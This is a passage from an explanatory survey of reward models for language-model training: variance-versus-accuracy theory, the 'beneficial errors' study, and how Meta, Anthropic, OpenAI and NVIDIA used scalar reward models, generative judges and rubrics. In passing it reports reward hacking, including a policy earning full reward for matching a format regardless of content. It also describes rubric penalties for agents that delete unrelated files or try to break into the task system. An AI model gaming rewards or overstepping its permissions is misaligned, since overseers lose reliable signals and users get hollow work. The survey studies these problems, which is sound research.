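$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

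For the tablecloth scores and a policy that gives each response 25%, the variance is 0.94. For a policy that gives A 97% and each of the others 1%, the same scores have a variance of 0.10. The variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy. Accuracy does not determine the variance, because if the scores are 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, every pair is still in the right order, but the variance under the first policy falls to about 0.000001.

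Their first theorem is a lower bound on training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward for a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \ge C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the average runs over the training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the length of the responses and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times longer.

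The reason is easiest to see in a *tabular* policy, which has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function. At the start of training, apart from a constant factor, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. With the original scores, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.25 × 1.3, or 0.325. With the compressed scores the rate is 0.000375, almost 900 times slower. A slow start alone wouldn't prove the theorem, since training could pick up speed. Razin and colleagues therefore show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The policy's parameters hardly move for a long time. That is why the bound holds for the true reward as well as for the one used in training: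 a policy that barely changes can't get much better by any measure.

The bound gives the direction of the effect, but it is far too loose to predict how long a real training run will take. The denominator of the constant $C$ includes 8 times the square of the maximum response length. For responses of up to 512 tokens, a target gain of 0.1 and a weak KL penalty, $C$ is about five billionths, before it is divided by a term for how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. That sensitivity can also grow during training, which could in principle offset a low variance.

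Multiplying the scores by 1,000 would solve the problem if training used exact gradients. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses per prompt, and when the scores are nearly equal, noise can dominate the estimate. Multiplication enlarges the noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and the trends stayed the same. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training the reward model to separate responses by a larger margin, but leave both for later work. Dividing by the group's spread, as GRPO does, raises the same concern.

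### Good rankings and good teachers

The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. The first ranks every pair correctly but keeps all its scores within an interval of width $1/T$. By a version of the bound for tabular policies, training then takes time at least proportional to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The second gives one good response $y$ a score of 1 and all other responses scores near zero, and ranks those others in the wrong order. If the KL penalty isn't too strong, the policy learns to produce $y$ in time of order $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of $y$.

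In the tablecloth example, the second reward model could score A at 1, D at 0.2, C at 0.1 and B at 0.05. It ranks the three pairs that include A correctly and the other three incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 responses, the same construction gets only 999 of 499,500 pairs right, or 0.2%. Even so, in the four-response example only A scores above the policy's average of 0.34, so A's probability rises and the others fall. A's logit initially rises about 440 times as fast as it does under the compressed but perfectly ordered scores.

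The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, and at nearly every level some reward models improve a policy quickly and others slowly, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. It also doesn't cover long training runs. A policy trained for long enough on an inaccurate reward model can start to lose true quality, and an accurate reward model gives some protection against that.

The third theorem concerns the reuse of one reward model for several policies. We can add a fifth tablecloth response, E, which is to put the cloth in the freezer and then crack off the wax, and assume it is as good as A. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while a second does the same for E. For a policy that gives A a probability of 25% and E one in a million, the reward variance is 0.75 under the first model and 0.000004 under the second. This policy learns quickly from the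 first model but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. The result reverses for a policy with the two probabilities swapped. Razin and colleagues give both groups of policies the same average true reward at the start, so the difference doesn't come from one group being better.

For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal, whatever the policy and the number of draws. If the reward model orders all responses as the true reward does, the highest-scored draw is also the best one, and no other selection rule can return a better draw. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, so it is unaffected by compressed scores that would nearly halt reinforcement learning.

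The proposition covers only perfect accuracy, and real reward models make mistakes. If the original tablecloth scores are the true quality, a reward model that swaps A and B but orders everything else correctly has an accuracy of 83%. With 16 draws, it returns B almost every time, for an average quality of 1.21. The reward model with the order A, D, C, B has an accuracy of 50%, but it returns A almost every time and averages 1.97. With four draws, the more accurate model does slightly better, averaging 1.33 against 1.25, because A is more often missing from the draws and the order of the rest matters more. So accuracy alone doesn't determine which imperfect reward model is better for best-of-n either, and mistakes about the top responses reduce average quality more as $n$ grows.

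When rejection sampling selects within a prompt, it works the same way, since it also keeps the highest-scored sample. The proof doesn't cover the fine-tuning that follows, and Razin and colleagues leave rejection sampling and DPO-style methods as open questions.

The second and third theorems prove that certain reward models exist, but not that training produces them. They also assume a tabular policy, in which raising the probability of one response does not raise the probability of similar ones, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all responses and prompts. All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether reward variance matters for real language models.

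### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward so that they could measure it without hiring annotators. They relabeled UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs. The share of pairs from the policy they were about to train, a version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, and the remaining pairs used UltraFeedback's own responses. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept it perfectly accurate but made its scores nearly flat on those prompts. They normalized each reward model by its standard deviation over 5,000 sampled responses, which put the models on one overall scale but left the sixth model's scores nearly flat on the same prompts.

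They then trained Pythia with each reward model using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The sixth reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model did better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. The variance of ArmoRM's rewards for this policy was 0.256, while the learned reward models ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from ArmoRM. More accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

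The table gives correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch for this experiment and four variations on it. The last column averages variance with accuracy measured both on-policy and off-policy.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
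| Pythia 1B, with reward models normalized differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia 1B, with another model as the true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia 1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' own training data | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

The first row is the most favourable to variance. Each correlation rests on only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but have low reward variance. Among the five trained reward models in the first row, variance and on-policy accuracy rise in the same order, from 0.314 and 58.7% to 0.630 and 66.0%, so we can't tell from them which property matters. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy won't always correlate negatively with the gain.

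The link between variance and the training reward is much steadier, with a correlation of 0.98 in the first experiment and 0.66 to 0.94 in the others. This correlation tests the first theorem more directly. Whether a faster rise in training reward improves true quality depends on accuracy, which explains why the combined measure has the highest correlation in every row. Even that correlation is weak in the last row, probably because the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755.

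In a second set of experiments, closer to ordinary reuse, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models to train six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training every time. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses. For the Pythia 1B policy, its score rose by 0.47 while the true reward rose by only 0.11, the smallest gain among the four reward models.

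The best reward model changed with the policy. Two of the policies started from the same base model, Llama 3.2 1B. For the version that the researchers had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest true gain, 0.320, against 0.278 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. For the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the smallest gain, 0.097, against 0.124 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. These differences exceed the spread between repeated runs. (RewardBench 2's training experiments point to a related dependence, on whether reward model and policy descend from the same base model.)

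GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for four of the six policies, however, so the reversal was not typical, although for one of those four the differences among all four reward models were within the noise. The ranking also depended on the algorithm. With GRPO in place of RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its advantage on the first Llama policy, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B dropped from third place to last on Pythia 1B. A developer who reuses a reward model with a new policy can reasonably expect some gain, but the old ranking of reward models may not hold.

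### When a wrong score helps

Accuracy penalizes every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, classifies errors by their effect on reinforcement learning. The analysis covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a *linear softmax* policy, in which each response's logit is a weighted sum of its features. When no two responses share features, the logit's rate of change is again $\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$, and most of the classification follows from that formula.

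An error is usually *benign* if the wrong score lies below the policy's average. The factor $r(y) - \bar r$ is then negative, so the response loses probability, and a slightly higher or lower score would make little difference. The exception is an error on the best response, which training should make more likely. An error is also benign if the policy almost never produces the response, because $\pi(y)$ is then close to zero. The proof of this second case requires a starting probability that is exponentially small in the training time, so it guarantees little for long runs.

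The familiar *harmful* error is a high score for a bad response, which the policy then learns to produce. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious one, a middling score for a bad response that the policy already gives often. The score may be too low for the policy to end up preferring that response, but it can hold up training for a long time.

By contrast, a *beneficial* error gives a low score to a mediocre response. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the rest. The average reward starts at zero, so the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because its logit rises eight times as fast, the mediocre response takes nearly all the probability,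 and the policy gets stuck there. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average drops to −0.9. Only the best response is then above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost to the mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best one is rare enough at the start. If the best response starts with probability $p$, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, while training on the reward with the error takes at most on the order of $1/p$. Because the exponents are close, reducing $p$ by a factor of a million raises the ratio of these two bounds by a factor of only 2.9, so training may never come near the limit that "arbitrarily long" describes. The result also depends on the two responses having nothing in common. If learning the mediocre response also makes the best one more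 likely, rewarding the mediocre response may do no harm, and may even be necessary when the two are extremely similar.

Starting variance can't explain this effect. In the simulation, the true reward has a starting variance of 0.82 and the version with the error has only 0.19, yet training is faster with the error. Training on the true reward slows because its variance collapses later, once the policy almost always gives the mediocre response. A high starting variance, the quantity in Razin and colleagues' theorem, therefore doesn't guarantee fast learning.

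An error that helps a reward model train a policy can make the same model worse for other uses. Suppose a reward model ranks the tablecloth responses A, C, D, B, with the incomplete but useful answer B at the bottom. This might help reinforcement learning reach A sooner. In best-of-4, however, it lowers the average true quality from 1.68 to 1.37, because whenever A is missing from the draws, the dry-cleaner response or even the hot-wash response is chosen over B. For best-of-n, no error can improve on perfect accuracy. A filter using this ranking would discard B, and an evaluation would underrate any model that tends to write it.

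Shang and colleagues found the same kind of stalling in real language models. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and having each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one. When the model got credit only for satisfying both, it could learn both, but in about half of the runs it learned neither. With some other pairs of constraints, half credit worked well despite a large difference in difficulty.

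### Accuracy that allows for harmless errors

If some errors don't matter, a measure that ignores them should predict training results better. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* counts a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$ as correct when

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on that prompt, which they estimate from ten samples. A wrongly ordered pair is forgiven if the rejected response scores below this average, since reinforcement learning would push its probability down anyway. The measure has to be computed again for each policy, but this takes little compute next to a training run.

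They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared both measures with the gain in true reward, again using ArmoRM as a stand-in for true reward. The rank correlation, recomputed from their published results, rises from 0.14 to 0.29 for Llama 3.2 3B and from −0.11 to about 0.4 for Llama 3.2 1B. It barely changes for OLMo 2 1B, from −0.21 to −0.19, and stays at 0.34 for Qwen3 1.7B. The Qwen model had no instruction tuning, and its starting responses probably scored so low that almost no error fell below the average. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to write the responses did not consistently help. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts instead of the training prompts made the predictions considerably worse.

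These measures did not predict a severe failure with one of the 13 reward models, InternLM2 1.8B. It ordered 82.8% of the test pairs correctly, the sixth-best result, and gave OLMo the largest true gain of any reward model. But when Shang and colleagues used it on Llama 3.2 1B, the true reward collapsed, and a GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. The other 12 reward models all produced win rates between 69% and 76% on the same policy. The policy learned something bad, which is a more drastic failure than the slow learning the third theorem describes. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the failure either, since the model scored 85.0% and the scores ranged from 82% to 90%. On the 3-billion-parameter model in the same Llama family, it produced a win rate of 70.4%, so a developer who had tried it there first would have had little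 reason to expect trouble with the smaller model.

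## Training reports: what developers have used reward models for

Razin, Shang and their colleagues worked with small policies and used one reward model in place of human judgement. Companies that build language models for the public train much larger policies and pay people to compare responses. Their technical reports show which uses of a reward model occurred together in real systems. The reports also show that the scorer was usually a scalar reward model until about 2024, and that NVIDIA and others have since done much of the scoring with language models that write out a verdict and programs that check an answer.

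### Early systems with one scorer for several jobs

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of them. They tried using the reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n with up to 64 answers. (They called the second method rejection sampling, though no fine-tuning followed.) For the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the plain imitation model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning to the imitation model's 58% of the time.

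Best-of-64 has an advantage because it generates 64 answers per question and can visit many more websites before choosing one. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that the reward model's errors may have been harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning, because most of the comparisons came from imitation and best-of-n policies. They didn't test these explanations separately. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n improved little on best-of-n alone, perhaps because both exploited the same errors in the reward model, and because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied and leaves less to choose from.

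The researchers also used the reward model's score, together with human ratings, to choose the imitation model's training length and sampling temperature. This tuning removed much of reinforcement learning's initial apparent advantage. For experiments on model size, they instead trained a separate "validation" reward model on different comparisons. It predicted human preference well as long as the model being evaluated had not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

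*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar combination at Anthropic. A 52-billion-parameter reward model supplied the score for reinforcement learning. Anthropic had already used an earlier version for best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 samples, in the assistant that crowdworkers talked to, and those conversations produced 54,000 new comparisons. Anthropic raised the crowdworkers' pay after they pointed out that this assistant was slower. The researchers also used the final reward model to compare the quality of the datasets collected over time.

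Bai and colleagues were more careful about using a reward model to judge the policy it had trained. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for reinforcement learning and the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. The experiments also included policies much smaller than the 52-billion-parameter models that had written the reward models' training responses. Some of those runs were unstable, and Bai and colleagues think this was probably because the small models' responses were unlike those the reward model had been trained on.

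Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting 1.4 million comparisons and training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model had trouble learning both. Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth it used only rejection sampling, and after that it ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the answers that the reward model had selected from it, so a single round of scoring provided training data for several models.

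During PPO, Meta used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as sensitive or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Preference pairs alone don't justify using the same threshold for every prompt, but Meta's annotators had also labeled responses as safe or unsafe, so the company could test the threshold. Of the responses it flagged, 89% were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all unsafe responses.

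Meta also used the latest reward models to choose among candidate versions in each round, and saved human evaluation for the major ones. In a test with three annotators per answer, the scores agreed well with human ratings on a seven-point scale. Meta warns that its reward model may favour its own chat model, so it also had GPT-4 judge the same comparison with ChatGPT. The lead shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. With human raters, the largest Llama 2 model had almost no lead, winning 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tying 31.5% and losing 32.5%. The human test used different prompts, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat a reward model's win rate as a prediction of what people will prefer.

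### Llama 3 and selection without reinforcement learning

A year later, Meta no longer used reinforcement learning against a reward model, but still used a reward model to select fine-tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training (all training after a model has learned to predict text). In each round, the latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from annotators, and the reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. Meta then ran DPO, mainly on the newest human comparisons. It had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

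So the reward model influenced the policy through the examples it selected. It never gave the policy a training signal directly, and it wasn't the main source of labels for DPO. Selecting examples suits a reward model that ranks responses more reliably than it measures how much better one is than another.

The developers also used the reward model to filter data. They counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama 3 model, prompted to grade it, gave it full marks. The two measures often disagreed, and accepting examples that passed either one found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test set. The disagreement means that neither measure could replace the other, but the combined filter found more good examples partly because it accepts more examples overall. To remove near-duplicates, the developers ranked similar dialogues by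 quality score times difficulty before deciding which to keep.

The developers used other tools for what the reward model couldn't judge well. For multilingual prompts, they checked that responses were in the right language and script before using the reward model to choose among them. For about a million synthetic coding dialogues, they ran the code and its tests. Code from rejection sampling was often mixed with prose and couldn't always run, so earlier versions of Llama 3 graded it for correctness and style, and the developers kept only responses with perfect scores. Benchmark results then fell because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. The developers fixed this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

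A 2024 commentary in the newsletter Interconnects described much the same pipeline at Apple, where reward models filtered data and selected responses. Apple also used best-of-n with a reward model to choose which of several fine-tuned models to start reinforcement learning from, by estimating how much each could still improve. The model that scores best before reinforcement learning isn't always the best afterward. A policy whose average answer is mediocre but whose best of 16 is excellent has more room to improve.

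### Nemotron-4 and reward models for others to use

NVIDIA released its reward model as a separate product so that other developers could score and filter data with it. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to align the accompanying chat model. Half were preference data for training the reward model and for preference fine-tuning, and half were for supervised fine-tuning. A synthetic data pipeline that used the reward model as one of its judges produced over 98% of the fine-tuning data.

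Unlike the usual Bradley-Terry reward model, this one predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then combines them into one score with a weighted sum. NVIDIA chose this design because it was better at separating real helpfulness from length. Ratings also help with reuse because each applies to a single response, whereas a preference pair records only a difference and so leaves scores free to shift by a constant for each prompt. To the extent that annotators apply the scale consistently, a helpfulness of 3 means the same for a question about candle wax as for one about eggs.

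NVIDIA used a reward model to score synthetic dialogues and dropped those below a set threshold. It also had one model answer both synthetic prompts and prompts from real users. The answers to real users' prompts got lower helpfulness scores, so NVIDIA concluded that those prompts were harder. That comparison makes sense only if scores for different prompts are on the same scale. Because answers to hard prompts tend to score lower, a fixed threshold will tend to remove more answers to hard prompts than to easy ones, as the code filter for Llama 3 did.

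For preference pairs, NVIDIA used a known answer or a checking program where one existed. Elsewhere it first used a prompted language model as judge, then switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of a set of difficult comparisons. The judge was right on 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. That judge was a weak baseline, since the same report lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 80.6% and several versions of GPT-4 at between 70% and 76% on the same set. The reward model's advantage over the best general models of the time was therefore about six points. According to Interconnects, NVIDIA's preference training also weighted a variant of DPO by the reward model's scores, which kept some of the information about the size of the quality gap between responses that ordinary DPO discards.

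| Report | Reinforcement learning | Choosing responses | Filtering or labelling data | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nakano and colleagues | Yes | Best-of-n at answer time | None reported | Model sizes, with a separate reward model |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Best-of-n while collecting comparisons | None reported | Datasets, and policies with a separate reward model |
| *Llama 2* | In the last rounds | Rejection sampling | None reported | Successive versions of the chat model |
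| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | No, DPO instead | Rejection sampling | Filtering | None reported |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | No, a variant of DPO | None reported | Both | Difficulty of prompts |

### Why developers kept retraining

Several of these systems used a series of reward models. For Llama 2, Meta scored each round's samples with the best reward model it had at the time. Annotations arrived weekly, and before each new version of the chat model, Meta collected comparisons between responses from the latest existing version. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model in each round on all the comparisons collected so far.

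Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little training data. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and trained a new reward model on data that included those comparisons. The comparisons became harder to judge as the responses improved. Even the final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of comparisons from the original assistant, 70% of those from the best-of-n assistant and 67% of those from the newest policies.

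They also tested whether the fresh comparisons helped. With identical training settings, they trained one policy against a reward model built on about 44,000 comparisons from the original assistant, and another against a reward model built on the same number drawn evenly from the three stages of collection. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence than most training reports offer, because it rules out dataset size as an explanation. It doesn't completely isolate the reward model's effect, since the two policies also trained on different prompts, taken from their respective comparisons.

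Interconnects attributes rounds of training mostly to practicality, because annotation companies deliver data in batches and small runs let a team catch problems early. Training in six rounds therefore doesn't prove that the first five reward models became unreliable.

Meta carried its preference data over from round to round. It used all of the data for the reward model but mainly the newest batches for DPO, which gains more from responses like the policy's own. Public comparisons between other companies' models did no visible harm to the Llama 2 reward models, and Meta left them in, hoping they would make the reward models harder to exploit. Preference data can also fail to transfer between models. The Interconnects post recounts that a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried without success to use preference data collected for one model on another, though this was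 a single attempt under a small contract.

Developers who retrain a reward model each round therefore pay for the computing again, but they spread the cost of old annotations over every later version. For Meta, the annotation cost was probably large. Interconnects estimates, based partly on rumour, that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data.

### Generative judges, rubrics and checkers

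NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes three stages of reinforcement learning. The first and last use tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program or a judge can compare the outcome with something known. The middle stage uses human preferences, with a generative reward model scoring the responses.

The roughly 350,000 verifiable tasks include mathematics problems, coding problems with up to 50 unit tests, multiple-choice science questions and office tasks in which a program compares the final state of a database with the correct one. The report lists a language model as the judge for about 15,000 of them, or 4%, mostly questions about long documents. It doesn't give the sampling rates for the tasks, so the judge's share of the training signal may be higher or lower. The checkers are strict and take little compute, but they test only what they were programmed to test. In one set of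 tasks, the model had to summarize a document in a prescribed data format, and it received full reward for matching the format, whatever the summary contained.

For the middle stage, NVIDIA took Qwen3-235B, an open language model from Alibaba that reasons before answering, and trained it to judge. Given a conversation and two responses, the judge discusses both, rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then places the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Training was itself reinforcement learning, with the reward

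$$R = -10\, I_{\mathrm{format}} - |P_{h1} - G_{h1}| - |P_{h2} - G_{h2}| - |P_r - G_r|,$$

where $P$ stands for the judge's numbers, $G$ for the annotators', the subscripts $h1$ and $h2$ for the two helpfulness ratings and $r$ for the ranking. $I_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the annotators gave 5, 2 and a ranking of 1, and the judge gives 4, 2 and 2, the reward is −2. Human preference data still does the teaching here, but the scorer learns ratings as well as an order, and it learns to write an argument first.

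The judge then has to produce rewards for 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per training step. Comparing every response with every other would take 120 comparisons per prompt, or 15,360 per step. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Every response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of any preference for one position. A response's reward is the average of its two ratings. When two responses tie, the ranking separates them. For example, with ratings of 4 and 4 and a ranking of 2, the first rating rises to 5.5 and the second falls to 2.5.

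This saving makes each response's reward depend on which two neighbours it happened to get, a drawback the report doesn't measure. NVIDIA itself may not have been satisfied with the method, since *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a later NVIDIA model, goes back to comparing all pairs to get a better signal. It reuses the preference data and the recipe for the judge, but doesn't specify whether it also reuses the trained judge.

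*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that Shopee, an online marketplace, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge once, on a fixed set of preferences, and froze it before reinforcement learning began. Where a reference answer exists, a response gets a reward of 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. Once all of a policy's responses to a prompt meet that standard, the reward variance is zero and the prompt no longer provides a training signal.

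Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a given task, provide a finer standard. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a language model grades research reports on each criterion from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 gives a score $s_r$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average weighted by importance,

$$R_{\mathrm{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}.$$

A rubric for the tablecloth might give a weight of 3 to removing the solid wax and 2 to removing the residue. Response A would earn full marks on both and score 1. Response B, which stops after the scraping, would score 3/5, or 0.6. The actual training reward also includes smaller terms for format, citations and tool use.

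Criteria can also forbid actions. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent uses software tools and its reward is normally $c$, the share of required criteria it meets. If the agent causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$. An agent that meets every required criterion but also deletes an unrelated file therefore gets 0, while one that meets half of them without side effects gets 0.5. An attempt to break into the system that runs the task earns −0.25. A scalar reward model could learn to prioritize avoiding such behavior over completing the task only indirectly, from many examples.

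Training on many kinds of task may also make any one scorer's faults less damaging. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once led to less reward hacking (collecting reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than NVIDIA's earlier method, which trained on each task in a separate stage.

Some developers still use separately trained reward models. *From Clicks to Preference* uses one to rank 50 candidates per context in a query-suggestion system, and the small agents trained with PPO in 2026 also relied on one. Both are narrow settings with many similar outputs to score. At NVIDIA, by contrast, a reasoning judge now supplies the reward for reinforcement learning from preferences, and prompted language models filter synthetic science data. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Nano to choose the best of several solutions, so the policy itself does the best-of-n selection.

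### Can a general judge replace a trained reward model?

One could argue from all this that dedicated reward models are no longer needed because the general language model is now the reusable component. It costs nothing extra to build, and the same weights can check medical answers or coding style with only a change of prompt. It can use a rubric, a reference answer or a source document, none of which a scalar reward model normally receives, and the developer can switch when a better model comes out. Written criteria also don't go out of date when the policy changes, as preference data can.

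The open model gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training as a judge, labelled the preference pairs for LLM-jp-4. In *Rubricon* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded a model's responses to health questions during training, then graded its responses on the held-out test against rubrics written by experts. Training on Rubricon's automatically written rubrics gave higher test scores at every checkpoint than training on a rival method's rubrics. Both versions had the same judge, so the comparison between rubrics is fair. The absolute scores are less trustworthy, because a policy that had learned to exploit this judge's grading would also score well on the test.

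Developers have often trained a general model before using it as a reward model, even when they could have used it as it was. NVIDIA and Shopee did so before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that medium-sized models often struggle to apply complicated rubrics. Its solution was to have several frontier models grade the same responses, then train a smaller judge to reproduce their median grade for each criterion. This judge is a dedicated reward model that costs less than the general models it copies.

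*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested the value of such training directly, with judges and policies of 4 billion parameters. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, policies trained against the specially trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf version. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 94% of comparisons. When the judge reasoned first, the policy trained against the specially trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. With reasoning, special training therefore helped only if the developer stopped training the policy before it declined too far. In a separate test, the most accurate judge did not produce the best policy, which fits the theory about accuracy and variance.

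Another drawback of a judge that writes out its reasoning is the computation it needs. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) notes that with generative judges, all three stages of reinforcement learning (writing responses, scoring them and updating the policy) take substantial computing power. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge uses 22 billion of its parameters to process each token and the policy about 3 billion, so judging takes roughly seven times as much computation per token as writing responses. The difference hardly matters for a few thousand responses, but in a long training run it may decide whether to use such a judge.

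A scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and its scores always form a single order, whereas a judge that compares pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pan and colleagues list two further biases of AI judges: they favour a response because of its position, and they favour text they wrote themselves. The second is a particular risk if one general model both writes and grades the data. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA ran its prompted judge on every pair twice, once in each order, and kept only the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. This doubles the number of calls and doesn't remove errors that are unrelated to order.

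These points don't favor scalar reward models in particular, which have their own biases and cannot consult a reference. In 2023, Meta's helpfulness model scored 63% on Meta's own test comparisons, against 59% for GPT-4, but general models have improved enormously since. Training a judge for its task still seems worthwhile when it has to score thousands of responses at every step of a long run. A prompted general model is a reasonable choice when the volume is small or the criteria are explicit, as they are in much filtering and evaluation work.

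### What the reports leave out

A training report describes the pipeline that produced a finished model, and developers have little reason to discuss methods that failed or made no difference. They may also report improvements without numbers. In *Llama 2*, Meta reports that the third version of the chat model had become worse at rhyming and that mixing in the best samples from earlier rounds brought considerable improvement, but it gives no figures. More broadly, a 2025 book on RLHF by Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well.

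Training reports usually lack an ablation, a second run that leaves out one component and keeps the rest. Meta didn't publish a Llama 3 trained on randomly chosen responses instead of the ones the reward model scored highest, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the selection contributed. Pan and colleagues similarly complain that in reward design generally, the algorithm, data and sampling method all change along with the reward, which makes the reported gains hard to interpret and harder to reproduce. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier papers to support its choice of a generative judge over a Bradley-Terry model.

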